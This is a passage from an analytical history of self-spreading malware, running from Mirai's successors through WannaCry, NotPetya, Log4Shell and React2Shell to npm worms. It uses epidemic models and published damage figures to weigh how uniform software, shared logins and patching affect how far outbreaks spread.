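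After the source code became public, competing groups ran their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 sets of command servers that shared no infrastructure with one another, all recruiting from much the same devices.

### Deutsche Telekom and the case for fewer systems

The router exploit behind the November peak used a flaw in the service through which internet providers manage customers' routers. On 26 November the exploit cut off about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers. Bursztein writes that the attackers compromised all these routers, but also that a bug in this version of Mirai knocked them offline during the attempt. Mirai's worldwide total never rose much above 600,000, so most of the routers probably crashed without joining the botnet.

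Deutsche Telekom could update its routers remotely and patched them soon afterwards. Most of the devices that Mirai had infected through passwords had no such update system, but their number fell sharply in a few networks. Telefónica Colombia lost 98.5% of its bots between September and February, and it and two other providers accounted for 30% of the total decline. Antonakakis and colleagues think these providers may have taken action. If so, they removed about 70,000 bots without relying on the devices' owners.

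They also argue for less variety. They think the many implementations of Telnet and web servers made devices harder to maintain, and they welcome the industry's move to a handful of operating systems. This is close to Spafford's position in 1988. The Deutsche Telekom case supports both sides, since one flaw quickly disabled 900,000 routers and one company could repair them centrally. Having fewer systems helps only if somebody maintains them, and nobody maintained XiongMai's firmware this way.

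### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Attackers still use Mirai's code and methods. A botnet called Aisuru appeared in late 2024 and was launching record attacks by mid-2025. It infects routers, cameras and recorders, often through newly discovered firmware flaws. In October 2025 its operators used it to start another botnet, Kimwolf, which mainly infects Android television boxes.

Kimwolf reaches devices that home routers shielded from Mirai's random scanning. Its operators use residential proxies, services that pass their customers' traffic through other people's home connections, to get into a home network and look for devices that offer Android Debug Bridge, a maintenance service. According to Xakep.ru's *Aisuru и Kimwolf. Как хакеры превратили прокси в инструмент заражения* (2026), many of the infected devices were sold with proxy software already installed.

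Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru* reports the network company Lumen's measurements of Kimwolf, which had about 800,000 devices by mid-October 2025. Most of the new devices came directly from vulnerable proxy services. Kimwolf's growth therefore seems to have depended mainly on how many homes those services covered, so the logistic model probably describes it poorly. The security company Synthient published Kimwolf's method on 2 January 2026, which slowed the botnet, but Krebs on Security (2026) notes that several others then copied the method.

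Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, reported an attack of 31.4 terabits a second by the Aisuru/Kimwolf botnet, according to Root.cz's *Botnet AISURU/Kimwolf vytvořil rekordní DDoS útok o síle 31,4 Tbps*. The attack lasted only 35 seconds, but its traffic was about 50 times what hit Krebs's blog in 2016. Cloudflare estimated that Aisuru and Kimwolf together included up to 4 million devices.

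On 19 March 2026, US authorities seized command servers and domains used by four botnets: Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* says that the four had infected more than 3 million devices. Seizing servers leaves the devices vulnerable, so other attackers can infect them again. According to figures that Censys cites from Nokia, a network equipment maker that took part in the operation, Kimwolf broke up into more than 20 competing botnets, and the number of devices taking part in attacks each day rose from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million.

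Censys adds two weaker measurements of its own. The number of known Aisuru servers more than doubled within four months of the seizures, but that count comes from a public database that anyone can contribute to. The number of devices exposing Android Debug Bridge directly to the internet fell by just over 500 and then recovered. A change of 500 is weak evidence about a botnet of millions of devices, most of which are probably behind home routers.

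Shared firmware also remains a problem. In July 2026, more than 500,000 hosts were still running Boa, a web server whose developers abandoned it in 2005. Chip makers include Boa in the software kits for their chips, so a device maker may not know that its product contains it. Owners usually cannot remove it themselves.

### Rules against default passwords

The UK's rules for connected consumer products, in force since 29 April 2024, ban passwords shared by all units of a product. Each unit must have its own password or let the user set one. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a secure default configuration and security updates, but as adopted in 2024 its main duties apply only from December 2027. Censys notes that in the United States, a 2020 law covers devices the federal government buys, while a labelling scheme for other products is voluntary.

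Even a weak password would have stopped the original Mirai if each device had its own. With a random six-digit code on each device, ten guesses per visit would succeed in one visit out of 100,000, and at one visit every 12 minutes a device would stay clean for more than two years on average. K would fall by a factor of about 16,000, and an infected device would take roughly two years to infect another. R0 would be below 1 as long as owners rebooted their devices more often than that. Random memory layouts have a similar effect.

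An attacker could still concentrate on one device. At one guess a second, finding a six-digit code takes less than six days on average, which is why Bursztein also recommends limiting login attempts.

There is little evidence so far that the rules have reduced the number of infected devices. The growth of the botnets after the UK ban took effect is a poor test of the ban, because it covers only new products sold in the UK and old devices stay in use for years. Neither the UK nor any EU country was among the ten with the most Mirai infections in September 2016, when Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam alone had over 40% of them. The rules could have a wider effect through white-label manufacture, because a supplier that changes its firmware for one market may find it cheaper to sell the same version everywhere. XiongMai's second set of default logins in 2018 suggests this will not happen without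 pressure.

Attackers can also break into devices without guessing passwords. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes a botnet that reuses Mirai's code. Evooo1Bot guesses passwords but also exploits at least ten known flaws, the oldest from 2007, according to a report by the security company Fortinet, published in Japanese as ASCII.jp's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026). A unique password does not protect a router against those flaws, or a television box against proxy software installed before it was sold.

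## 2017: WannaCry and NotPetya

In 2017, two worms spread with the help of a leaked exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 Windows computers in May, largely by scanning the internet. NotPetya began on 27 June with a Ukrainian accounting program and spread inside company networks, where it also took over machines that had been patched against the exploit. Both worms encrypted data and demanded a ransom, but NotPetya's creators had no way to restore the data it encrypted.

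### The flaw and the leaked exploit

The flaw was in Server Message Block (SMB), the Windows file-sharing service that Conficker had attacked in 2008 through a different flaw. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and its *MS17-010* (2017) explained that an attacker could take over a server by sending it specially crafted messages. Two days later, CISA's *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017) encouraged users and administrators to install the patch.

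A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, the NSA's exploit for this flaw, on 14 April, four weeks before WannaCry appeared. The people who wrote both worms therefore had a working exploit from the start. Owners had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry and 105 before NotPetya, compared with 26 before Blaster and 185 before Slammer.

### How WannaCry spread

Each copy of WannaCry scanned its local network and random internet addresses at the same time. When it found a machine with the flaw, it used EternalBlue to install itself there. Britain's National Audit Office reported in its *Investigation* (2017) that the attack began on the morning of 12 May and affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. A few days after the attack began, a White House adviser put the number at 300,000.

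Neither figure comes with an hourly count, so nobody can fit a growth curve to them. If the worm grew from one host to 200,000 in ten hours, its average growth rate was about 1.2 an hour and its doubling time 34 minutes, a little slower than Code Red. The true rate could be lower if the attackers started from many machines, or higher if the worm took less than ten hours.

Researchers have fitted a model to WannaCry on a smaller scale. *Cyber Network Resilience against Self-Propagating Malware Attacks* (2022) uses recordings of the worm, whose operators can configure how it spreads. Some infected machines in these recordings stopped scanning for a while and then resumed, so the model adds a dormant state to the usual susceptible, infected and recovered ones. *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (2022) reports that this model fits the recordings much better than the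 SI model and three other standard models.

An extra state makes any curve easier to fit, but here the dormant periods were visible in the data. They slow the outbreak without changing the epidemic threshold, which is

λ₁β / μ = 1

where β is the infection rate per connection, μ is the recovery rate, and λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which machines can reach each other. If every machine has d contacts, λ₁ is simply d, and the threshold is the one that Kephart and White found for viruses on diskettes. Dormancy drops out because a machine that wakes up still has its remaining scanning time ahead of it.

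### The kill switch

Before a new copy of WannaCry encrypted or scanned anything, it tried to contact a web domain with a long, meaningless name that nobody had registered. If the domain answered, the copy quit. Its creators may have wanted to hide the worm from analysts, whose test systems often answer every request, but this is only a guess.

On 12 May a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered the domain to track the outbreak, not knowing that this would stop it. Copies that were already running could keep scanning, but on most of the new machines they reached, the worm did not encrypt files or scan for more targets.

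The kill switch worked only where a new copy of the worm could reach the domain. If a share q of victims could not reach it, for example because their organisation sent all web traffic through a proxy server that the worm could not use, the reproduction number would fall from R0 to qR0. With a growth rate of 1.2 an hour and owners who clean infected machines after 24 hours on average, R0 is about 29, so q would have to be below 3.5% to end the outbreak. Inside a network with no access to the domain, q is 1 and the worm spreads as before. An administrator who blocked the domain because it was associated with malware would have disabled this protection.

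Records of which machines contacted the domain also exist, but they are hard to interpret. Between 15 May and mid-September, British health authorities identified 92 more organisations whose systems had tried to reach the domain. The National Audit Office notes that some may have caught the worm after the kill switch was active, while others may have contacted the domain as part of their own security work.

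At a doubling time of 34 minutes, another hour would have more than tripled the number of infected machines, as long as enough vulnerable machines remained.

### Why most victims ran Windows 7

The antivirus company Kaspersky found that about 98% of the WannaCry-infected machines it observed ran Windows 7. Early news reports had blamed Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped issuing routine patches in 2014. But when the security company Kryptos Logic tested the worm on XP, the exploit usually crashed the machine before the worm could install itself. The exploit did not work on Windows 10, although that version also needed the patch.

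Most infected devices in England's National Health Service (NHS) also ran Windows 7, according to the National Audit Office. This is weaker evidence than Kaspersky's figure, because more than 90% of NHS devices used Windows 7 and only about 5% used XP. Windows 7 would have accounted for most infections even if the worm had worked equally well on both.

XP machines were therefore a small part of the vulnerable population, even though they had the flaw and no patch. A crash still put them out of use, and some were important. Manufacturers had built XP into medical equipment such as MRI scanners, which hospitals could not patch themselves, and NHS authorities complained that the manufacturers' support was often poor. Hospitals could have separated the scanners from the rest of the network, but staff might then have had to transfer images by hand. Microsoft released a patch for XP immediately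 after the outbreak.

Windows 7 users had been able to patch since March. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April, but the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether hospitals had followed them. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 of the 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. None had passed, and NHS Digital had no power to make them improve.

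WannaCry spread both directly from the internet and through N3, the network that connected all NHS sites in England. The National Audit Office says that infected organisations could have protected themselves by managing their internet firewalls, whether or not they had patched. That would have stopped infections directly from the internet, but a trust that blocked SMB on its internet connection and accepted it from N3 could still have been infected.

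### What WannaCry did to the NHS

WannaCry locked staff at 34 NHS trusts out of their devices. Another 46 trusts reported no infection but did report disruption, often because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution or shared systems with an infected trust. The worm also infected 595 general practices. Five trusts had to send emergency ambulances elsewhere.

Large trusts were more likely to be infected. Of the 34 infected trusts, 23 had more staff than the median trust, compared with the 17 expected by chance. A worm has more ways into a large network and more machines to infect once it is inside. Some trusts told the auditors that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows, some of them unsupported. Having several versions gave these trusts more systems to maintain without the protection of unrelated software, much as Spafford had feared in 1988.

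NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated a total of 19,494 from the usual ratio of follow-up to first appointments. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used hospital records and found about 13,500 more cancellations than expected at infected trusts. The two estimates are compatible because NHS England's was not limited to infected trusts.

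Ghafur and colleagues compared infected with uninfected trusts from April to June 2017, allowing for differences between trusts and days of the week. In the week of the attack, infected trusts had about 6% fewer admissions per day. Planned admissions fell by 9% and emergency admissions by 4%. About 3,800 fewer patients visited their emergency departments. Total activity across all trusts was not abnormally low, so other hospitals may have treated many of these patients.

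The study found no difference in deaths in emergency departments, but it could easily have missed one. Its confidence interval extends about 0.1 deaths per trust per day in either direction. Over a week, across the 28 or so infected trusts with such departments, that is roughly 20 deaths, compared with a normal total of about 60. Ghafur and colleagues call mortality a crude measure of harm. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had urgent appointments cancelled, and nobody knows how long they waited for new ones.

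Ghafur and colleagues valued the lost hospital activity at £5.9 million. The health department estimated £19 million in lost output and about £73 million more for IT support, mostly to restore data and systems afterwards. The department assumed that the attack had disrupted 1% of all NHS care, including general practice, while Ghafur and colleagues measured only hospital activity and left out repairs. The department's larger figure is also uncertain, because most infected trusts could not say what the attack had cost them.

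*Ransomware*, a study of attacks on Windows networks, cites an internet search in May 2019 that found more than a million machines with the old file-sharing protocol, SMB version 1, still enabled. This is an upper limit on the number open to EternalBlue from the internet, because some of those machines may have had the patch installed.

### NotPetya enters through a tax program

NotPetya reached its first victims through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes, so their computers did not have to be visible to a scanner. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes how attackers planted a back door in the program and used it to install NotPetya at companies across the country, including the Ukrainian subsidiaries of multinationals. The back door arrived in M.E.Doc's own updates, so companies exposed themselves by keeping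 the program current, which is normally good practice.

From the first machine, NotPetya looked for others on the same network. It attacked unpatched machines with EternalBlue and a second exploit from the same leak. It also contained a version of Mimikatz, a program that extracts logins from a computer's memory. Windows kept logins in memory so that users did not have to retype their passwords each time they opened a shared folder. If an administrator had logged in to repair a computer, the administrator's login could still be there.

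NotPetya used these logins with Windows' ordinary tools for remote administration. To a patched machine, the worm looked like an administrator installing a program, and the patch had no effect on that. (Crosignani and colleagues describe EternalBlue as a tool for harvesting passwords, but it was Mimikatz that did this.)

NotPetya's victims saw a ransom demand copied from Petya, ransomware from 2016. But the attackers had not kept track of the decryption keys, so paying the ransom could not recover the files.

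### Maersk

The Danish shipping company Maersk is the best-documented victim. Adam Banks, who ran its technology at the time, told Computer Weekly that NotPetya infected 55,000 client machines and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, "when it basically ran out of things to infect".

In the logistic model, a worm that spreads from one host to 99% of 62,000 in seven minutes has a K of 2.2 per minute and a doubling time of 19 seconds, which is slower than Slammer but about 75 times as fast as Code Red. The seven-minute figure comes from a manager's later account, not a published measurement. The model is only a rough guide here because a single machine with an administrator's login could attack a large part of the company without help from other infected machines.

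The published figures differ in places. Banks said that NotPetya destroyed 49,000 laptops and about 3,500 of 6,200 servers, although he also described 7,000 servers as infected, and he counted 1,200 applications. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications. In both accounts, Maersk lost most of its personal computers and more than half of its servers.

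NotPetya infected only Windows machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* reports that Maersk's Linux systems, mainframes and storage network survived, so the company still had its backups. But the index of those backups was on an infected server.

The company had also lost nearly every copy of Active Directory, the Microsoft database of users, machines and access rights on which its Windows network depended. Organisations keep several copies in case one machine fails. Maersk's copies were all on the same network and ran the same system, and the worm could reach every one that was switched on. One copy survived in Lagos because a power cut had taken it offline. Maersk flew the drive out on its corporate jet and used that copy to rebuild the network.

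The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware* reports that the attack affected loading and unloading systems at 76 ports. Maersk handled most of its business by hand for a time, but its volume fell by only about 20%. The company expected a loss of $200 million to $300 million, according to its *Interim Report Q2 2017*.

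### Attribution and the 10 billion dollar estimate

According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, in January 2018 the CIA attributed NotPetya to hackers connected to Russian military intelligence, the GRU. Meyer (2018) reported in *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’* that the US and British governments publicly blamed Russia the following month. Russia denied responsibility. In October 2020 the United States charged six GRU officers over NotPetya and other attacks. Crosignani and colleagues conclude that the attackers wanted to paralyse Ukraine's government, banks and companies, and that the damage to foreign companies was unintended.

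Many accounts put NotPetya's total damage at more than $10 billion, a figure the journalist Andy Greenberg published in *Wired* in 2018. It came from a White House assessment, which Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to the president, confirmed to Greenberg. The White House did not publish its method, so others cannot check what it counted. Sources that repeat the figure, such as the security company Aviatrix, add no evidence for it.

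The losses that companies themselves reported are much smaller. Crosignani and colleagues found eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia with published costs:

| Company | Reported cost, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Merck | 670 |
| FedEx | 400 |
| Maersk | 300 |
| Mondelez | 180 |
| Reckitt Benckiser | 117 |
| Nuance | 92 |
| Beiersdorf | 43 |
| WPP | 15 |

Together they lost about $1.8 billion. This figure excludes all losses in Ukraine, all governments and hospitals, unlisted companies, and some large victims for which Crosignani and colleagues lacked data, such as the French manufacturer Saint-Gobain. The true total must be higher, but for it to reach $10 billion, these omissions would have to account for about four fifths of it. Some of the reported losses may also overstate the damage. Beiersdorf's account of the attack, for instance, included €35 million in sales that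 were only delayed by a quarter.

### Losses passed on to customers

NotPetya also harmed companies that it never infected. Crosignani and colleagues compared each of 233 customers of the eight companies with firms in the same industry, country and size group. For example, they might compare a medical equipment maker that shipped with Maersk to one that used another shipping line. After the attack, the customers' operating profits fell by 1.3% of their assets relative to the comparison firms, which is about a quarter of the median firm's profit.

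Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva put these customers' losses at $7.3 billion, four times what the infected companies had reported. The estimate is imprecise because the 1.3 percentage points behind it have a standard error of 0.6, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 2.5 points. MLex reported a loss of $15 billion, apparently from an earlier version of the study. The published article, *Pirates without borders* (2023), keeps the fourfold ratio.

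Adding the $7.3 billion to the $1.8 billion would not confirm the White House figure. The two estimates probably cover different things, and customers' lost profits are not all losses to the economy, since some of the missing sales presumably went to competitors.

Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the infected companies' suppliers or on their customers' customers. Direct customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most, so having several suppliers limited the economic damage, much as using different software can limit an outbreak. Affected customers drew on bank credit to maintain investment and employment. Afterwards they were more likely than other firms to find new suppliers and to drop the ones NotPetya had hit.

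### Two very different epidemics

| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| How it reached an organisation | mainly scanning | M.E.Doc, or a link to an infected network |
| How it spread inside | EternalBlue | EternalBlue, a second exploit and stolen logins |
| Best-documented victim | NHS: 34 of 236 trusts infected | Maersk: most PCs and over half of servers destroyed |
| What ended the spread | registration of the domain | no more machines within reach |

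WannaCry was the kind of epidemic the logistic model describes, at least on the open internet. It reached many organisations but left most NHS trusts uninfected.

NotPetya did not scan random internet addresses, so an organisation without M.E.Doc or a connection to an infected network was at little risk, even if its machines were unpatched. Machines inside an infected network were very likely to be infected. The total number of victims therefore depended less on the number of vulnerable machines worldwide than on which organisations the worm entered and how large their networks were.

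The damage to the NHS and Maersk is hard to compare because the kill switch cut WannaCry short on its first day and WannaCry, unlike NotPetya, could not steal logins. But the NHS's software was hardly less uniform than Maersk's, with Windows 7 on more than 90% of its devices. The NHS's 236 trusts were responsible for their own security, whereas Maersk's worldwide network depended on one directory of accounts.

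### What shared administration added

When a worm has several routes of entry, the usual formula combines the shares of hosts vulnerable to each route. NotPetya's routes depended on each other, because the exploit could take over a machine that held the login needed to enter all the others. A simple example shows the effect of shared logins separately from the effect of shared software.

Suppose a company has 1,000 Windows machines and has patched the flaw on 95% of them. The worm gets in and uses the exploit to infect the 50 unpatched machines. Each of these has a 2% chance of holding an administrator's login that works on every machine. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%, and in that case the worm takes over all 1,000.

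If the same machines are divided into ten groups of 100, each with administrators whose logins work only in that group, the exploit still reaches all 50 unpatched machines, but a stolen login exposes only the 100 machines in its group.

| Machines infected on average | 95% patched | 99% patched |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only, no stolen logins | 50 | 10 |
| Stolen logins work in one group of 100 | 141 | 30 |
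| Stolen logins work everywhere | 654 | 191 |

The software is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from administration. Shared logins also limit what patching achieves. A patched machine is immune to a worm that uses only an exploit, whereas patching made NotPetya less likely to find a powerful login but did not limit the damage once it had one.

The example assumes that logins are spread independently over the machines and that the worm has time to search all of them. In practice an administrator may use the same few machines every day, so how far the worm gets may depend on whether it reaches one of those.

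WPP, a British advertising group, reported that it lost only $15 million because its systems were not fully integrated. Relative to assets, its loss was about a twelfth of Maersk's. The comparison is weak evidence at best, since an advertising agency can work without its central systems more easily than a container port can. But Banks also concluded, in the Computer Weekly account, that companies must control privileged access, meaning the accounts with power over many machines.

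NotPetya ran only on Windows, so the uniformity of Maersk's software set the upper limit on how many of the company's machines it could infect. Stolen logins that worked on many machines helped it get close to that limit despite the patch. A company can limit the reach of stolen logins without buying a different operating system by giving each administrator access to fewer machines, but it then has more accounts to manage and more work whenever it makes a company-wide repair.

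## 2018 to 2026: mass exploitation without a worm, and self-spreading code in package registries

After NotPetya, no worm spread among ordinary computers on the scale of WannaCry, although botnets descended from Mirai kept growing among routers and cameras. Four explanations are common. Firewalls and address translation, which lets an office or household share one internet address, hide most machines from scanners. Automatic updates close flaws sooner. Random memory layouts and similar protections make buffer overflows harder to exploit. Criminals prefer to choose their victims, because a worm attracts attention and infects many machines that earn them nothing.

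Two later flaws, Log4Shell and React2Shell, are tests of these explanations. Both gave attackers an easy way into a great many servers, but neither led to a large worm.

### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to keep logs. Until December 2021, a logged message could include a lookup instruction that made Log4j fetch code from a server named in the message and run it. An attacker only had to get a program to log such a message, for instance by sending it in place of the browser's name in a web request.

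*The Race to the Vulnerable* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2022) cites a Google estimate that the Log4j flaw affected 17,000 packages, or 4% of Maven Central, a large repository of Java code. Like the database engine that Slammer attacked, Log4j was often hidden inside other products. The *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry by the Cyber Safety Review Board, notes that no complete list of Log4j's users exists. One federal department spent 33,000 hours responding to the flaw.

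The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, disclosed the flaw on 10 December, but Cloudflare had seen an exploit on 1 December, and Hiesgen and colleagues recorded their first scan at about 23:00 UTC on 9 December. According to *Unraveling Log4Shell* (2025), a security company saw mass scanning surge within two hours after somebody posted the details on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Within five days Cloudflare was detecting 400 attempts a second.

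Very few machines made these attempts. Shadowserver's *Log4j Scanning and CVE-2021-44228 Exploitation* (2021) counted 69,505 events from 2,121 addresses in less than a week. *The Log4j Incident*, by Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024), found 2,023 sources in two months, and one address in Russia sent 80% of the traffic during the largest peak. By comparison, Code Red scanned from 359,000 addresses in fourteen hours. Hosting companies, which rent out servers, were the largest identifiable origin of the Log4Shell scans.

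Nobody knows how many scans led to a break-in. Hiesgen and colleagues monitored unused addresses, which have nothing to break into. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that attackers had exploited Log4Shell less than many experts predicted, but it found no authoritative source of data on exploitation. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks continued for years, but from a smaller group of recurring sources.

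Many specialists expected a Log4j worm. *Forecasting log4j worms* (2021) describes a panel of twelve security professionals who put the chance of one within 90 days at 66%. The organiser later scored the question "No", even though an existing botnet that added the flaw to its methods would have counted as a "Yes".

That verdict is debatable. Hiesgen and colleagues cite reports that the Mirai and Muhstik botnets were using the flaw to spread within a day of its disclosure. FortiGuard Labs' *Mirai Malware that Allegedly Propagates Using Log4Shell Spotted in the Wild* describes a Mirai variant with the exploit, but *Forecasting log4j worms* notes that malware researchers were disputing the possible cases. If any of these programs spread by itself, it stayed too small to show up in the number of scanning addresses.

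### React2Shell and MOVEit

React2Shell was a flaw in React Server Components, which many websites use to build pages on the server. A single web request could take over a vulnerable server. The developers published the flaw and its patches on 3 December 2025, and Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports that attacks began within hours.

Rapid7 confirmed in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) at 4:30 p.m. Eastern time on 4 December that a working exploit was public. Less than three hours later, the first exploit reached a network of 511 unused addresses in India that Singh, Yadav and colleagues were monitoring for *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (2026). The machine that sent it went on to make 169,301 connections to that network during the month, roughly a sixth of the total.

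Singh and colleagues counted 735 scanning addresses in a month, which makes a large worm very unlikely. If a worm had infected 29,000 servers and each had tried six random addresses a second, as slowly as Code Red, about 1,700 of them would have reached the monitored network in one day. That is more than twice the number seen in the whole month.

This does not rule out smaller botnets, and CyberInsider's *React2Shell exploitation explodes as botnets now join the fray* reports that botnets were taking part. The number of scanning addresses also rose faster in the third week. But most of the new addresses belonged to networks that were already scanning, which fits rented servers better than victims scattered across the internet.

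Cyber Daily reports that the Shadowserver Foundation was tracking more than 77,000 vulnerable addresses on 6 December, and that Palo Alto Networks had seen more than 30 organisations compromised. The count of compromised organisations is a minimum, since it comes from one security company. By 7 December, the number of vulnerable addresses had fallen to 29,000, according to CyberInsider. Patching may not explain the whole drop, because hosting companies had also introduced emergency protections, and a filter that blocks a researcher's test can make an unpatched server look safe.

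The MOVEit attacks of 2023 had a clearer victim count. MOVEit is a Progress Software program for transferring files between organisations. The criminal group Clop began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in it around 27 May, four days before Progress published a patch. Clop stole files from the servers, then demanded money in return for not publishing them. The security company Emsisoft later counted more than 2,700 affected organisations. Many of them had never run MOVEit and lost data because a supplier, such as a payroll company, used it.

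### Why attackers did not need a worm

React2Shell affected public web servers, which have to accept connections from strangers, so firewalls cannot explain why it produced no worm. The 77,000 vulnerable addresses slightly outnumbered Slammer's known victims and were about six times as many as Witty's. A worm that tried 1,000 addresses a second from each infected server would have doubled every 39 seconds. Firewalls do help explain why such a worm would no longer reach the home and office desktops that made up much of Code Red's population.

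Automatic updates were little help either. Site owners had to install a new version of React and then rebuild and redeploy their applications, as ThaiCERT's *“React2Shell” Vulnerability Actively Exploited* (2025) advised. Even if patching caused the entire drop from 77,000 to 29,000 servers, and the drop took only one day, owners were fixing about 4% of the remaining servers an hour. At Code Red's scan rate, a worm among 77,000 servers would have initially grown at 39% an hour, so fast patching helps mainly if it happens before a worm is released.

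Memory protection could not have stopped either exploit, because neither needed to guess a memory address. Log4j followed instructions that its developers had deliberately allowed in log messages. React accepted references that led from an attacker's data to JavaScript's built-in function for creating and running new code. Memory protection may well have prevented worms that used other exploits.

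The criminals' motives fit the evidence better. SecurityWeek's *Threat Groups Reportedly Working on Log4Shell Worm* reports that, according to the researcher Greg Linares, the groups considering a worm mostly wanted to extort victims or sell access to them. VPNCentral's *React2Shell attacks hit 766 Next.js hosts in 24 hours* describes a web dashboard that one group exploiting React2Shell had for browsing its victims and sorting their stolen credentials. Criminals need not choose victims before breaking in. Clop, for example, could take data from every server it reached and negotiate afterwards.

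But motives cannot be the whole explanation. It takes only one person to release a worm, and Casey Ellis of the security company Bugcrowd told SecurityWeek that a hobbyist might do it for no financial reason.

Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry, gave the same outlet a more convincing reason, saying that an attacker could already "spray the entire internet from one server". At Code Red's 2001 rate of six tries a second, one machine would have needed 23 years to try all 4.3 billion addresses, so the attacker needed the victims to do the scanning. ZMap, a scanning program released in 2013, can try them all on one port in about 45 minutes from a single computer with a fast connection, so using victims as scanners no longer saves much time.

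A worm also takes time and skill to build, while other attackers are already breaking in. A Log4Shell worm would have been especially hard to build because applications log different parts of a request. Hiesgen and colleagues saw scanners put the exploit in 157 different request fields at one site. Jake Williams of BreachQuest said that most vulnerable programs ran with limited permissions, so a worm would probably not survive a restart.

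### Contagion and parallel exploitation

When an attacker breaks into every host from his own machines, the result is parallel exploitation. It involves no contagion, because the victims do not infect one another. If the attacker can handle c hosts an hour, he needs

N / c

hours to break into all N vulnerable hosts. A scanning worm that starts from one host needs about

ln(N) / K

hours to reach half of them. With 100,000 hosts, a c of 10,000 and Code Red's K of 1.8 an hour, the attacker takes 10 hours to reach everyone, and the worm takes 6.4 hours to reach half. For a fair comparison, the attacker reaches half in 5 hours, and the worm reaches 99% in 8.9.

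The two methods are about equally fast here, but they respond in opposite ways when fewer hosts have the flaw.

| Vulnerable hosts | Worm reaches half | Attacker reaches half | Attacker reaches all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6.4 hours | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| 50,000 | 12 hours | 2.5 hours | 5 hours |
| 10,000 | 51 hours | 30 minutes | 1 hour |

The worm slows down because K falls with N, while the attacker working in parallel simply finishes sooner. (Below a certain N, he is limited by the time it takes to scan the internet instead.)

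A worm and an attacker working in parallel differ most below the epidemic threshold. If only 2% of Code Red's hosts (7,200) had run the flawed server and owners had cleaned infected hosts after a day on average, the worm would have died out after about seven infections. An attacker working in parallel could still have compromised all 7,200.

Diversity therefore limits the losses from parallel exploitation only in proportion to the share of hosts, m, that have the flaw. The attacker can reach all of these hosts, and the others do not protect them, because herd immunity exists only where victims infect others. If the attacker is short of time, patching one host can even make things slightly worse for the remaining vulnerable hosts, because he gets to them sooner.

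The rate of 10,000 hosts an hour is an assumption. The React2Shell group with the dashboard compromised 766 hosts in 24 hours, according to VPNCentral's account of Cisco Talos research. That is about 32 an hour, and at that rate compromising 77,000 servers would take about 100 days. But a shortage of vulnerable servers, rather than the group's capacity, may have limited the rate.

Blocking infected hosts can stop a worm, but it doesn't prevent further break-ins in parallel exploitation. Blocking the attacker's own machines works better, at least until the attacker switches to new ones. Singh and colleagues found that scanners targeting React2Shell relied on a few servers for the later stages of the attack, and suggest that defenders focus on those.

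Parallel exploitation reaches only hosts that the attacker's machines can contact. Worms often avoid this limit. Nimda and NotPetya, for example, used one infected machine inside a company to attack the others.

### The CrowdStrike outage

A flaw can also affect many machines at once without an attacker. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to its customers' Windows machines. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks.

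CrowdStrike's update system sent the faulty file to about 6.5 million machines an hour because it was already connected to all of them. No crashed machine passed the fault to another, so R0 was zero. Many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, before they could download the corrected file, so administrators had to repair them by hand.

As in parallel exploitation, diversity spared only the machines that ran a different security product. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the machines that crashed and waited 78 minutes before sending it to the rest, only about 85,000 would have crashed. However, when an update closes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, such a delay leaves the remaining machines vulnerable for longer.

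### Worms return in the npm registry

Self-spreading code remains useful to attackers when each victim gives them access they could not get from outside, as can happen when the victim publishes software. npm is the main public registry of JavaScript packages, ready-made code that developers build into their programs. Installing a package can run a script on the developer's machine. If the developer also publishes packages, the machine may hold a token, a secret that lets a program publish in the developer's name. The same test, whether each victim gives attackers new access, can be applied to flaws in AI models.

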